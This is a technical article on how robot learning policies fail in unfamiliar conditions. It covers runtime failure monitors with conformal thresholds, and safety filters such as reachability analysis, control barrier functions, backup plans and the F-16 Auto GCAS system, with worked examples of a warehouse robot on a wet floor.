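Some researchers expect more data and larger models to leave so few unfamiliar conditions that they hardly matter. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that once a model begins to recombine its skills, its capabilities grow faster than its data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* says that data no longer limit robotics, citing 270,000 hours of recordings. The company's next model, GEN-1, used half a million hours and succeeded more than 99 percent of the time on several tasks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

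The results from new homes support this view for average success at practised chores. MESA adds evidence that broad knowledge can make up for missing robot data. When two-armed tasks involved kinds of objects absent from the robot training data, π0.5's success fell from 69 to 19 percent. GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model with no training on the benchmark, scored 41 percent on the ordinary tasks and 52 percent with the new kinds of objects, though it was weak at passing objects between hands and at opening things.

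The opposing view is that rare cases never run out, however much data a company collects. A standard estimate from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose researchers record the type of drawer handle in each of 100 homes, and 20 homes have a type found in no other. The chance that the next home has a new type is then about 20/100, or 20 percent. If they survey 10,000 homes and 200 have a unique type, the chance is about 2 percent. New types become less likely as the data grows, but the chance of meeting one stays above zero as long as some types keep appearing in only one home.

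The number of training homes needed also depends on how quickly failures fall as homes are added. If every doubling of the number of homes halved the failure rate, cutting it from 44 percent to 1 percent would take 44 times the original number. If each doubling cut the rate by only a fifth, it would take about 130,000 times the original number.

In driving, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that failures in simulation fall with the computing power C used in training, roughly as

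failures = K + A · C^(−α)

The constant K is the part that more computing power would not remove if the trend continued. A different design or different data could lower it. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), for instance, one kind of planner improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes, while a diffusion-based planner kept improving at a steady rate up to the largest training set. As for data, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding scenes at random.

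Average success rates also don't show what a machine does when it fails. Wilcox and colleagues counted how often a policy completed the right task, S, and how often it completed a wrong one, D, then calculated S/(S + D). For π0.5 on the two-armed tasks, this ratio fell from 93 percent on ordinary tasks to 29 percent with new kinds of objects. Together with its success rate of 19 percent, that implies it completed a wrong task in roughly 46 percent of trials. This does no harm in a simulator, but a robot that did the same in a kitchen could put the wrong container on a hot stove.

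## Detecting unfamiliar conditions during operation

However varied its training, a policy will sometimes meet conditions that its data left out, and its actions may look as assured as ever. A runtime monitor is a component that watches a machine in operation and raises an alarm when its situation or behaviour looks unreliable. It takes in the sensor readings, the policy's internal activity, the proposed actions, or some mixture of these. From them it computes a score sₜ at each moment t, and it raises an alarm when

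sₜ > γₜ

where γₜ is a threshold that engineers set in advance. An alarm can slow the machine, stop it or call a person. Monitors differ mainly in how they compute the score.

### What the score measures

One kind of score is the distance between the current input and the training data. Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, because a slight movement of the camera changes almost every pixel. Most monitors therefore compare features, which are lists of numbers that a network computes to summarize each image, and measure the distance to the nearest training example or group of examples. If a pipe bursts in the warehouse, the features of the flooded aisle may be far from those of any aisle in the training data, but they may be close if the network has learned to ignore shine on the floor.

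A second score comes from an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data from different random starting values. Their outputs tend to be similar where the data constrain them and different elsewhere, so their disagreement serves as the score. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) notes that ensembles need a lot of computing power and can miss a change in the physics when the policy is confidently wrong. For example, ten policies trained on dry floors may all choose the same late braking point on a wet floor that looks dry.

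Other monitors use prediction error. In random network distillation, engineers take a network g with fixed random weights, whose outputs have no meaning, and train a second network f to reproduce those outputs on familiar inputs. Nothing in this training makes f match g on other inputs, so the score

s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

tends to be larger there. A monitor can also predict the machine's next readings, such as the warehouse robot's speed a moment after it brakes. If the robot slows less than predicted, the error reveals water that the camera missed, but only once braking has begun.

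The last common score measures the spread among the actions a policy might produce. Policies that refine random numbers into actions can give different actions for the same observation, so a monitor can sample a batch and compare them. Variation is not always a warning, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes how it complicates the detection of failures. If half of a robot's possible paths pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, they differ greatly, but all of them may be good. Entropy handles this case better than variance. The monitor divides the space of positions into cells, finds the share p_c of sampled actions in each cell c, and computes

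H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Two equally sized, tight groups of actions, each in its own cell, give an entropy of 1 bit, however far apart they are. Actions spread evenly over 16 cells give 4 bits.

### Setting the threshold

Engineers often set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the rate of false alarms. Suppose they have recorded M = 50 successful runs and want an alarm in at most δ = 5 percent of further successful runs. They take the highest score from each run and sort the 50 values. The threshold is the value in position

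⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ = ⌈51 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈48.45⌉ = 49

counting from the smallest, which makes it the second largest of the 50. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9 percent. With the 48th value as the threshold, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9 percent, which is too high.

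The method uses each run's highest score because a monitor checks many times during a run, and any check can raise a false alarm. With 50 checks a second and a false alarm in one check per thousand, 63 percent of 20-second runs would have at least one false alarm if the checks were independent.

The 5 percent limit applies to the average false-alarm rate across all the sets of 50 runs that the engineers might have recorded. For about 28 percent of such sets, the actual rate is above 5 percent. A 5 percent target also requires at least 19 runs, because with fewer, a new successful run has more than a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding even the highest recorded value. The calculation puts no limit on missed failures, because it uses no failed runs.

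More importantly, the calculation assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 51 runs is equally likely. This is reasonable when the new run takes place in the same conditions as the recorded ones, but it fails when conditions change, which is what the monitor is meant to detect. If the warehouse installs new lamps, the scores of harmless runs may all rise, and nearly every run may set off the alarm. Another change could make a dangerous run score lower than a normal one.

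Engineers can add altered conditions to the recorded runs. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to SAFE, a monitor that learns from successful and failed runs to predict failure from a policy's internal activity. The researchers added distracting objects and reworded instructions, both when training the monitor and when setting its threshold. On a real arm running the model π0, the monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But flagging every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. With another model, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the guarantee and may work less well on changes unlike the ones they added.

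### Unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that combines two of these scores and needs no examples of failure. One score comes from applying random network distillation to the policy's image features, and the other is the entropy of sampled actions. FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps so that one odd image does not trigger it, and it raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

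The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table). They changed the conditions in many runs, for example by twisting the rope about its own axis so that it sprang back after the robot put it down. This change was not visible in the first camera images.

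They also compared ways of combining the scores and setting the thresholds. The average results over the five tasks were:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm, as a share of the longest allowed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Set separately for each step, no guarantee | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal, varies over the run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
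| Both scores are high | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score is high | Set separately for each step, no guarantee | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The version that caught 92 percent of failures uses a threshold that the conformal guarantee does not cover, and it flagged about a third of the successful runs. The conformal versions flagged 13 and 16 percent, above their targets of 1 to 10 percent, probably because many test runs took place in changed conditions and the researchers used the same recorded runs to train the monitor and set its thresholds. They also chose the window length and threshold type that did best across these same tasks, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. Each real task had only 20 test runs.

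An alarm at 30 percent of the longest allowed run comes 18 seconds into a task with a 60-second limit. That may or may not be early enough, because this measure leaves out when the harm would occur. *ActProbe* (2026) comes closer to measuring useful warning. It reports that a monitor using only the policy's proposed actions raises alarms before a person could recognise the failure by sight.

FIPER can miss a confident wrong action, such as a smooth reach for the wrong object. If the sampled actions are not unusually spread out, the second score stays low and FIPER raises no alarm, however strange the scene is. Most failures in its five tasks did involve uncertain actions, but the policies tested were small and each had learned a single task.

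Results from other researchers are mixed. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, compared FIPER with seven existing monitors and their own. They scored each monitor by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs in which it raised no alarm. Guessing would score 50 percent. With the model OpenVLA on simulated household tasks, FIPER had the best balanced accuracy, 81 percent, but its alarms came, on average, 81 percent of the way through a failed run, counting each missed failure as an alarm at the very end. With real robots, its balanced accuracy was 80 percent on picking up cubes but only 51 percent on folding cloth. Some other monitors were early but inaccurate. In tests with π0, Diff-DAgger raised its alarms 16 percent of the way through, on average, but its balanced accuracy was 53 percent.

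Computing time also delays a warning. FIPER took 225 milliseconds per check in this comparison, including the time to sample many actions, while the policy alone took 67 milliseconds. The warehouse robot travels 45 centimetres in 225 milliseconds. A monitor by Liu and colleagues that uses only the camera images took 10 milliseconds, during which the robot travels 2 centimetres.

### Monitoring a humanoid's movements

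Humanoid robots need quick checks because they can fall within a second. Munn and colleagues describe an incident in their laboratory in which a humanoid, carrying a load not included in its training, made a violent movement and nearly hit itself. Their monitor, RAPT, checks about 140 readings, such as joint positions and speeds, 50 times a second. It learns from normal simulated runs to reconstruct these readings, or to predict the next ones when the robot is walking, using a memory of the recent past. It also learns how noisy each reading usually is, so it gives more weight to an error in a normally steady joint.

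RAPT raises an alarm if the error in any single reading or the average error across all readings is too large. In the RAPT paper's tests of different designs, using the largest error instead of the average raised the detection rate by 14 percentage points. A fault often affects only a few joints, so averaging over all the readings hides it.

Since real joints differ from simulated ones even when nothing is wrong, the robot first does a short normal run on the real hardware. Each threshold is the highest error in that run plus a margin of three or five standard deviations. This rule is practical but has no conformal guarantee.

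Simulated tests of RAPT covered 15 kinds of fault, introduced while a Unitree G1 humanoid walked, threw objects or performed one of two dances. With false alarms in 0.5 percent of normal runs, RAPT detected 67 to 75 percent of the faulty runs, depending on the task. The best earlier method detected 30 to 44 percent. On the real robot, RAPT detected 18 of 24 runs with disturbances such as pushes, soft ground, added loads and different footwear, and raised no false alarms in three normal runs.

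The real tests are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A monitor that wrongly flagged 60 percent of normal runs would still raise no alarm in three normal runs about 6 percent of the time. Part of RAPT's success also comes from a very simple check of whether any reading has left its normal range. That check alone caught 15 of the 24 disturbed runs, and the learned model alone caught 16.

RAPT computes its score in 1.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds between control steps. The delay before an alarm therefore depends mainly on how quickly a problem affects the robot's movements. A loose joint may affect them immediately, but a hole in the floor ahead has no effect until the robot steps into it.

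### Novelty and danger

Even a detector that identified unfamiliar conditions perfectly would be poor at detecting failure. In the FIPER tests of pushing the T-shaped object, half of the 300 runs took place in familiar conditions and half used an altered object. The policy failed in 60 percent of the familiar runs and succeeded in 29 percent of the altered ones. A detector that flagged every altered run and no familiar one would have caught 54 percent of the failures and flagged 42 percent of the successes. In the block-sorting task, it would have caught 92 percent of the failures but flagged 66 percent of the successes.

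Li and colleagues argue that common methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs fail because they measure something other than unfamiliarity. Some methods treat a classifier's uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, but a classifier can be uncertain about a blurred picture of a familiar object and confident about a strange object that resembles a familiar one. Others rely on distance between features, but a network learns features that help separate its training classes, and these may omit whatever is new about an input. Li and colleagues find that larger models, more data and better estimates of a network's uncertainty do not solve this problem.

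Networks that directly estimate how probable an input is can rate some unfamiliar inputs as more probable than their own training data. Munn and colleagues link this problem to how visually simple the inputs are. For example, a blank wall may be rated more probable than a cluttered shelf.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether these difficulties come from particular methods or from the problem itself. They proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm that learns only from familiar data can come close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar data.

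One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. Suppose a robot has never been trained on wet floors, and 1 percent of its familiar images contain a glint on the floor. A good detector should flag glints if most wet floors also produce them, and ignore them otherwise. The familiar images are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which detector is better.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible to learn even if no input can be both familiar and unfamiliar. Any finite set of familiar examples fits many different boundaries around the familiar region, and the detector has no unfamiliar examples to help choose among them.

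Detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always at least a known distance τ apart. The detector can then accept every input closer than τ to a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. However, the number of examples needed can be enormous. If an input has ten features, each divided into ten intervals, there are 10 billion combinations to cover.

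Practical detectors can still be useful despite these theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods do reasonably well on standard tests because the test data have helpful properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the original work, similarly finds that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones. It advises designing different detectors for different settings instead of expecting one to work everywhere. The gap is wide for an elephant on the road, but narrow or absent for a thin film of water on a warehouse floor.

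### When hazards are rare

Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if hazards are rare enough. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is hazardous, and a monitor catches 90 percent of hazardous runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. By Bayes' rule,

P(hazard | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

In 100,000 runs, the monitor raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are correct. In simulation, RAPT had a detection rate of roughly 72 percent and a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent. At those rates, about one alarm in eight would be correct.

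A monitor that catches 90 percent of hazards would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09 percent for half its alarms to be real. Guaranteeing that rate with conformal prediction requires at least 1,100 successful runs, while Römer and colleagues used 50 or fewer for each task. The required runs would also all have to come from the conditions in which the machine later works.

A high share of false alarms is acceptable if responding to them does little harm. In this example there are about 56 alarms for each real one. If slowing down always prevented the harm, it would be worthwhile whenever the harm was more than about 56 times as bad as a single delay, which an injury to a person easily is. Stopping a car on a motorway that often is harder to justify, because the stop itself can cause a crash. People who have to check each alarm may also stop taking them seriously.

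### Judging an error by its effect

Sinha and colleagues recommend that a monitor look for errors that affect what the whole machine does. Lecture slides by Bajcsy, *System-Level Anomalies*, give a driving example in which two predictions of another road user's path are equally inaccurate, but only one leads to a failure. A score based on the size of the error would be the same for both.

The slides present regret as a better measure. Let R(a, h) be the value of an outcome when the robot takes action a and the person does h. After an encounter in which the robot did â and the person did ĥ,

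regret = maxₐ R(a, ĥ) − R(â, ĥ)

Suppose the warehouse robot predicts that a person will stand still. If the person steps into its path, the robot should have slowed down, and the regret is high. If the person takes an equally long step away from the path, the robot's action was still the best one, and the regret is zero. Regret can only be calculated once the person has moved, so the robot cannot use it as an advance warning. Engineers can use it to choose which recorded errors to include in further training.

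To use this idea during operation, a monitor has to predict the effect of an action before the robot takes it. ReAP, the monitor that Liu and colleagues developed, uses two networks. The first learns from successful and failed runs to rate the risk in the current camera images. The second takes the image features that the first uses, along with the next batch of proposed actions, and predicts what the features will be after those actions. The first network then rates the risk of the predicted features. The monitor raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk is too high.

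With OpenVLA, the complete monitor had a balanced accuracy of 77 percent, slightly below FIPER's, but on average it raised the alarm 33 percent of the way through a failed run, compared with 81 percent for FIPER. The second network uses the proposed actions, since its balanced accuracy fell from 76 to 67 percent when the researchers replaced them with actions from another run of the same task. On real robots, the complete monitor reached 71 percent on folding cloth, 90 percent on stacking plates and 80 percent on picking up cubes.

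This approach requires recordings of failures, which are expensive or dangerous to collect when the failure is a collision with a person. The predictions can also be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. For example, if all the recorded runs took place on dry floors, the second network will predict a normal stop on a wet one. Safety filters that rely on learned models have the same problem.

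## Filtering actions through a computed safe set

A runtime monitor only raises an alarm, and a smooth reach for the wrong object may never trigger one. A safety filter checks every action the policy proposes, with or without an alarm, and changes any that would make a specified harm unavoidable. If s is the state and u the proposed action, the motors carry out

u_safe = F(s, u)

The filter F does not depend on how the policy chose u. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers can therefore retrain or replace the policy without verifying the filter again. A filter can also check each command within an action chunk, using newer sensor readings than the policy had when it computed the chunk.

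### Fixed limits

The simplest filters enforce limits that never change, such as a top speed, a maximum force, or a box that a robot's hand may not leave. If the policy asks for more than the limit u_max in either direction, the filter substitutes the limit:

u_safe = max(−u_max, min(u_max, u))

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used fixed limits on a controller for data-centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system discards settings that it has little confidence in or that break the operators' limits, then picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. A separate control system at the data centre checks that choice against its own limits before applying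 it. If the AI system breaks a limit anyway, the controls automatically revert to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the older hand-written rules at any time.

Cooling efficiency improved by 12 percent when the system took control, and by about 30 percent after nine months. DeepMind deliberately kept the system within a narrow range of settings, which gave up some possible savings. The gains show that a tightly limited system can still be useful, but Gamble and Gao do not say how often the limits blocked a setting, so it is unclear how much harm the limits prevented.

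Fixed limits suit cooling partly because temperatures change slowly compared with the position of a moving machine. A single top speed is a crude rule for the warehouse robot. The limit of 1.7 metres per second, which allowed it to stop within 2 metres on a wet floor, is too fast when an obstacle is 1 metre away and needlessly slow when it is 20 metres away. A better filter considers distance and speed together.

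### When it is still possible to stop

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states in which the machine is not breaking a rule now from states in which it can keep obeying that rule. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit it yet, but is certain to. The safe set contains only states from which the machine can still avoid the specified harm, so it excludes states like the car's.

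Ignoring any delay before the brakes take hold, the warehouse robot is in the safe set when the clear distance x is at least its braking distance from speed v, where a is the strongest braking the floor allows:

x ≥ v²/(2a)

At 2 metres per second on the dry floor, that distance is 1 metre.

From every state in the safe set, at least one available action keeps the machine in the set. A filter that always chooses such an action only needs to check the next state, because the set already accounts for later ones. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) contrasts this with a drone that checks only whether its next step is free of obstacles, and so flies straight at a tree until it is too close to turn.

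### Working backwards from failure

Reachability analysis finds the safe set by starting from the failures. Suppose the robot moves along a row of cells at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves at the new speed. It fails if it runs out of clear cells.

The first pass of the calculation marks a state as lost if even the hardest braking causes a collision in the next step. These states are speed 3 with zero or one clear cells, and speed 2 with none. The second pass adds speed 3 with two clear cells, because the hardest braking there leads to speed 2 with none, which is already lost. The third pass finds no more lost states, so all the remaining states are safe, and the robot needs at least three clear cells at speed 3.

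The general method gives each state a value instead of a mark:

V(s) = min{ l(s), maxᵤ V(T(s, u)) }

Here l(s) is the current safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and T(s, u) is the state that follows action u. V(s) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If l is negative only in a failure, the safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more. The filter accepts a proposed action if it leads to such a state, and otherwise takes the action that leads to the state with the highest V. To allow for gusts of wind or other disturbances, engineers calculate V assuming the worst disturbance at every step.

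Each additional quantity in the state multiplies the number of states to check, so calculating V exactly is practical only for simple models of a machine. For larger models, engineers often train a neural network to estimate V.

### Control barrier functions

A filter that steps in only at the edge of the safe set can cause abrupt braking. A control barrier function acts earlier and more gradually. It is a function h of the state that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it, and the filter requires

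dh/dt ≥ −γh

The margin h may therefore shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its current value. At the fastest permitted rate, it decays as h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. The filter selects the action closest to the policy's proposal among those that meet this requirement.

For the warehouse robot, a natural choice is the distance that would remain after a full stop:

h = x − v²/(2a)

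The clear distance shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − vu/a

Substituting this into the requirement and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With v = 2 metres per second, a = 2 m/s² and γ = 2 per second, the limits are:

| Clear distance x | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration u | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.0 m | 2 m/s² | The robot may speed up |
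| 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 0 | It may coast |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1 m/s² | It must brake at half strength or more |
| 1.0 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | It must brake fully |

If the policy brakes harder than the limit requires, the filter does not change its command. γ sets how early the filter intervenes. At a distance of 2 metres, the filter would require half-strength braking with a γ of 1, but would still let the robot speed up with a γ of 5.

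The barrier function must also account for how hard the robot can brake. Suppose engineers used only the distance to the obstacle, h = x, and let the filter set the robot's speed directly. The requirement would become v ≤ γx. With γ = 4, the filter would permit 2 metres per second until the obstacle was half a metre away, although the robot needs a metre to stop from that speed. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) identifies this as a general weakness of barriers that consider only the current clearance.

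### Keeping a backup plan

A suitable h is easy to find for a robot on a straight line, but hard to find for a legged robot or a car near the limit of its grip. Predictive filters don't need one, because they check a plan at every step instead. The filter predicts the state that would follow the proposed action, then searches for a plan that leads safely from there to a state where the machine can remain, such as standing still. If it finds one, the machine carries out the action and the filter stores the plan. Otherwise, the machine follows the last plan stored. If the machine starts with a valid plan and the predictions are right, it always has a safe plan to follow.

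Suppose the warehouse robot's backup plan is always to brake fully, and every 0.1 seconds the filter checks that this plan would still work after the policy's next action. The robot is moving at 2 metres per second on a dry floor, 1.3 metres from an obstacle, and the policy selects coasting. That would leave 1.1 metres, and the robot needs 1 metre to stop, so the filter allows it. At the next check, coasting would leave 0.9 metres, so the filter brakes instead, and the robot stops 10 centimetres from the obstacle. The barrier function in the table would have intervened much sooner, and at 1.3 metres it would already have required braking at 1.4 m/s².

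Late intervention is valuable in racing, where a car has to stay close to its physical limits to be fast. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies the method to racing and notes that such systems often need to balance performance and caution to suit the task. Filters in this family also differ in how often they interfere. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three of them by the set of states in which each leaves the proposed action unchanged.

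This kind of filter can be too cautious if it has few plans. If braking is the only plan, the filter rejects any action that leaves too little room to brake, even when the robot could easily steer around the obstacle.

### Switching to a trusted controller

Engineers can also pair a capable controller that they cannot fully verify with a simpler, verified one. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture. The capable controller normally runs the machine, and the verified one takes over completely when a safety condition is at risk of being violated. The switching rule has to leave enough time for the takeover. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, the system also needs a rule for handing control back, so that the two controllers do not keep alternating.

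The capable but unverified controller can be a person. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since late 2014. It uses precise navigation, the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The Air Force wanted pilots to fly low without interference, so the system activates only at the last moment, and pilots can override it.

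Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue by Auto GCAS in May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because the pages date from different times. AFRL also says that collisions with the ground cause 75 percent of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98 percent of them. The rescue counts can't confirm the 98 percent figure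 because they leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

The individual cases are still strong evidence, since an unconscious pilot can't pull up, although Popular Science reports two rescues over a Nevada training range in which the pilots woke during the pull-up and assisted. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the US Navy would install the system on two of its aircraft types.

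This method is unusually well suited to preventing aircraft from hitting the ground. The terrain is mapped and doesn't move, engineers know in detail how an F-16 responds to its controls, and one manoeuvre works in nearly every case. By contrast, a warehouse robot has to avoid moving people and pallets on floors whose grip can change within an hour.

### When the floor differs from the model

The warehouse robot's barrier function depends on a, and the wet floor changes a without changing the sensor readings. At 2 metres per second with 2 metres clear, the filter assumes a = 2, calculates a margin of 1 metre and permits coasting. If a is really 1, the true margin is

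h = 2 − 2²/(2 × 1) = 0

and the correct limit is u ≤ −1 m/s², which is the strongest braking the wet floor allows. Only immediate full braking avoids the obstacle.

Suppose the policy keeps driving as fast as the filter permits. The filter commands braking that increases steadily from zero, and for about 0.4 seconds the wet floor can provide it. By then the robot has slowed to 1.76 metres per second and is 1.21 metres from the obstacle, but it needs 1.54 metres to stop. Although the filter solves its equations correctly at every step, it then commands harder braking than the floor allows, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.8 metres per second.

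Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real machine differs significantly from it. This limits every method described here. In that case, reachability analysis would mark the wrong states as lost, a predictive filter would store a plan that doesn't work, and a switch to a trusted controller would come too late.

The estimated state can also be wrong. If the distance reading is 0.2 seconds old, the robot is 40 centimetres closer to the obstacle than the filter calculates. Even on a dry floor, its true margin is 0.6 metres instead of 1, and it should be braking at 0.8 m/s² while the filter still lets it coast. *Physical AI* therefore lists fresh estimates with justified error bounds, and a fallback for when no acceptable action can be found, among a filter's requirements.

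*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a design in which a neural network ranks possible actions by predicted risk and progress, and a fixed rule removes any that violate the robot's limits. An action that fails the rule never reaches the motors, however good its score. This safety guarantee depends on a cautious model of the robot and on sensors that correctly identify free space. The paper explicitly excludes unmodelled loads, blind spots and obstacles that bend. Each type of robot has its own rule, because one robot's stopping distance may be dangerously short for another.

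In simulated household tasks, using a network to rank the actions raised the success rate by 7 percentage points over using the rule alone. A network can therefore make a filtered robot more useful without weakening the rule, but it can't correct a rule based on incorrect assumptions about the floor.

### What extra caution costs

Engineers can design the filter for the worst floor they expect. With γ = 2 and an obstacle 2 metres away, the highest speed at which the filter lets the robot coast is:

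| Braking the filter assumes | Intended for | Highest coasting speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | Dry floor | 2.00 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | Water | 1.56 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | Oil | 1.19 m/s |

This drawback applies near every obstacle, even on dry floors, and the robot is still protected only up to the worst case the engineers considered. Errors in position and changes in load require separate margins.

Some filters vary their caution during operation instead. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter that adjusts as the robot becomes more or less certain about what a nearby person will do. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that adjusts a filter according to the filter's recent errors. ACoFi starts from a network that estimates the reachability value V. After each step, it compares the safety value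 it predicted for the action with the value it calculates from the next observation.

ACoFi then adds a margin q to the value that an action must reach. It chooses q to cover a share 1 − αₜ of the past overestimates, and updates αₜ by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With the settings α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each such error lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and each step without one raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is an error.

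Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee. In the long run, the share of errors approaches 20 percent, even if conditions change. If αₜ starts at 0.2, the theorem guarantees that the share is within about 3 percentage points of that target after 600 steps. After 20 steps the margin is 85 points, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the first moments in a new situation. The errors are also measured against the network's own later estimates, so if the network doesn't represent a hazard at all, both its prediction and its later value may look fine.

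The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals among obstacles, using camera images. Over 1,000 steps, the average results were:

| Filter | Steps in states the network rated unsafe | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 44 | 1.3 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0.8 |

ACoFi led to far fewer unsafe steps than a fixed threshold did, and with α = 0.4 the car reached at least as many goals. But both filters kept the car from reaching most of the nearly six goals it reached without a filter. And the warehouse robot's filter would adjust to water only after the robot had started braking.

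### Corrections that lead a policy astray

Even a filter with a perfect model can disrupt a learned policy. When it pushes a robot's arm aside to avoid a box, the arm may end up in a position that none of the demonstrations covered, where the policy's next actions are unreliable. The filter still prevents collisions, but the robot may repeatedly push against the limit or stray from its task.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this effect on a real robot arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. Their filter used a depth camera to locate the obstacle, represented it and the robot's hand as ellipsoids, and applied a barrier function to the gap between them. They trained two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task.

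The ordinary demonstrations included obstacles, but never in the way. Without the filter, models trained on these demonstrations hit the obstacle in every run, although they finished the task in 30 to 70 percent of runs. With the filter, there were no collisions, but π0.5 completed almost none of its tasks.

The researchers then replaced 150 of the 200 demonstrations. One new set showed the same tasks along curved or shifted paths with no obstacle, and another showed a person steering the arm over or around obstacles. The share of runs that ended in success without a collision, out of 20 for each entry, was:

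| Training and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary demonstrations, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The varied paths included no obstacles, but they helped because they covered more of the positions to which the filter might push the arm. With obstacles of new sizes, types and locations, both new sets still beat the ordinary demonstrations by at least 20 percentage points. Variety mattered more than quantity here too, since π0.5 still succeeded in 50 to 60 percent of runs on the sponge task with 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150.

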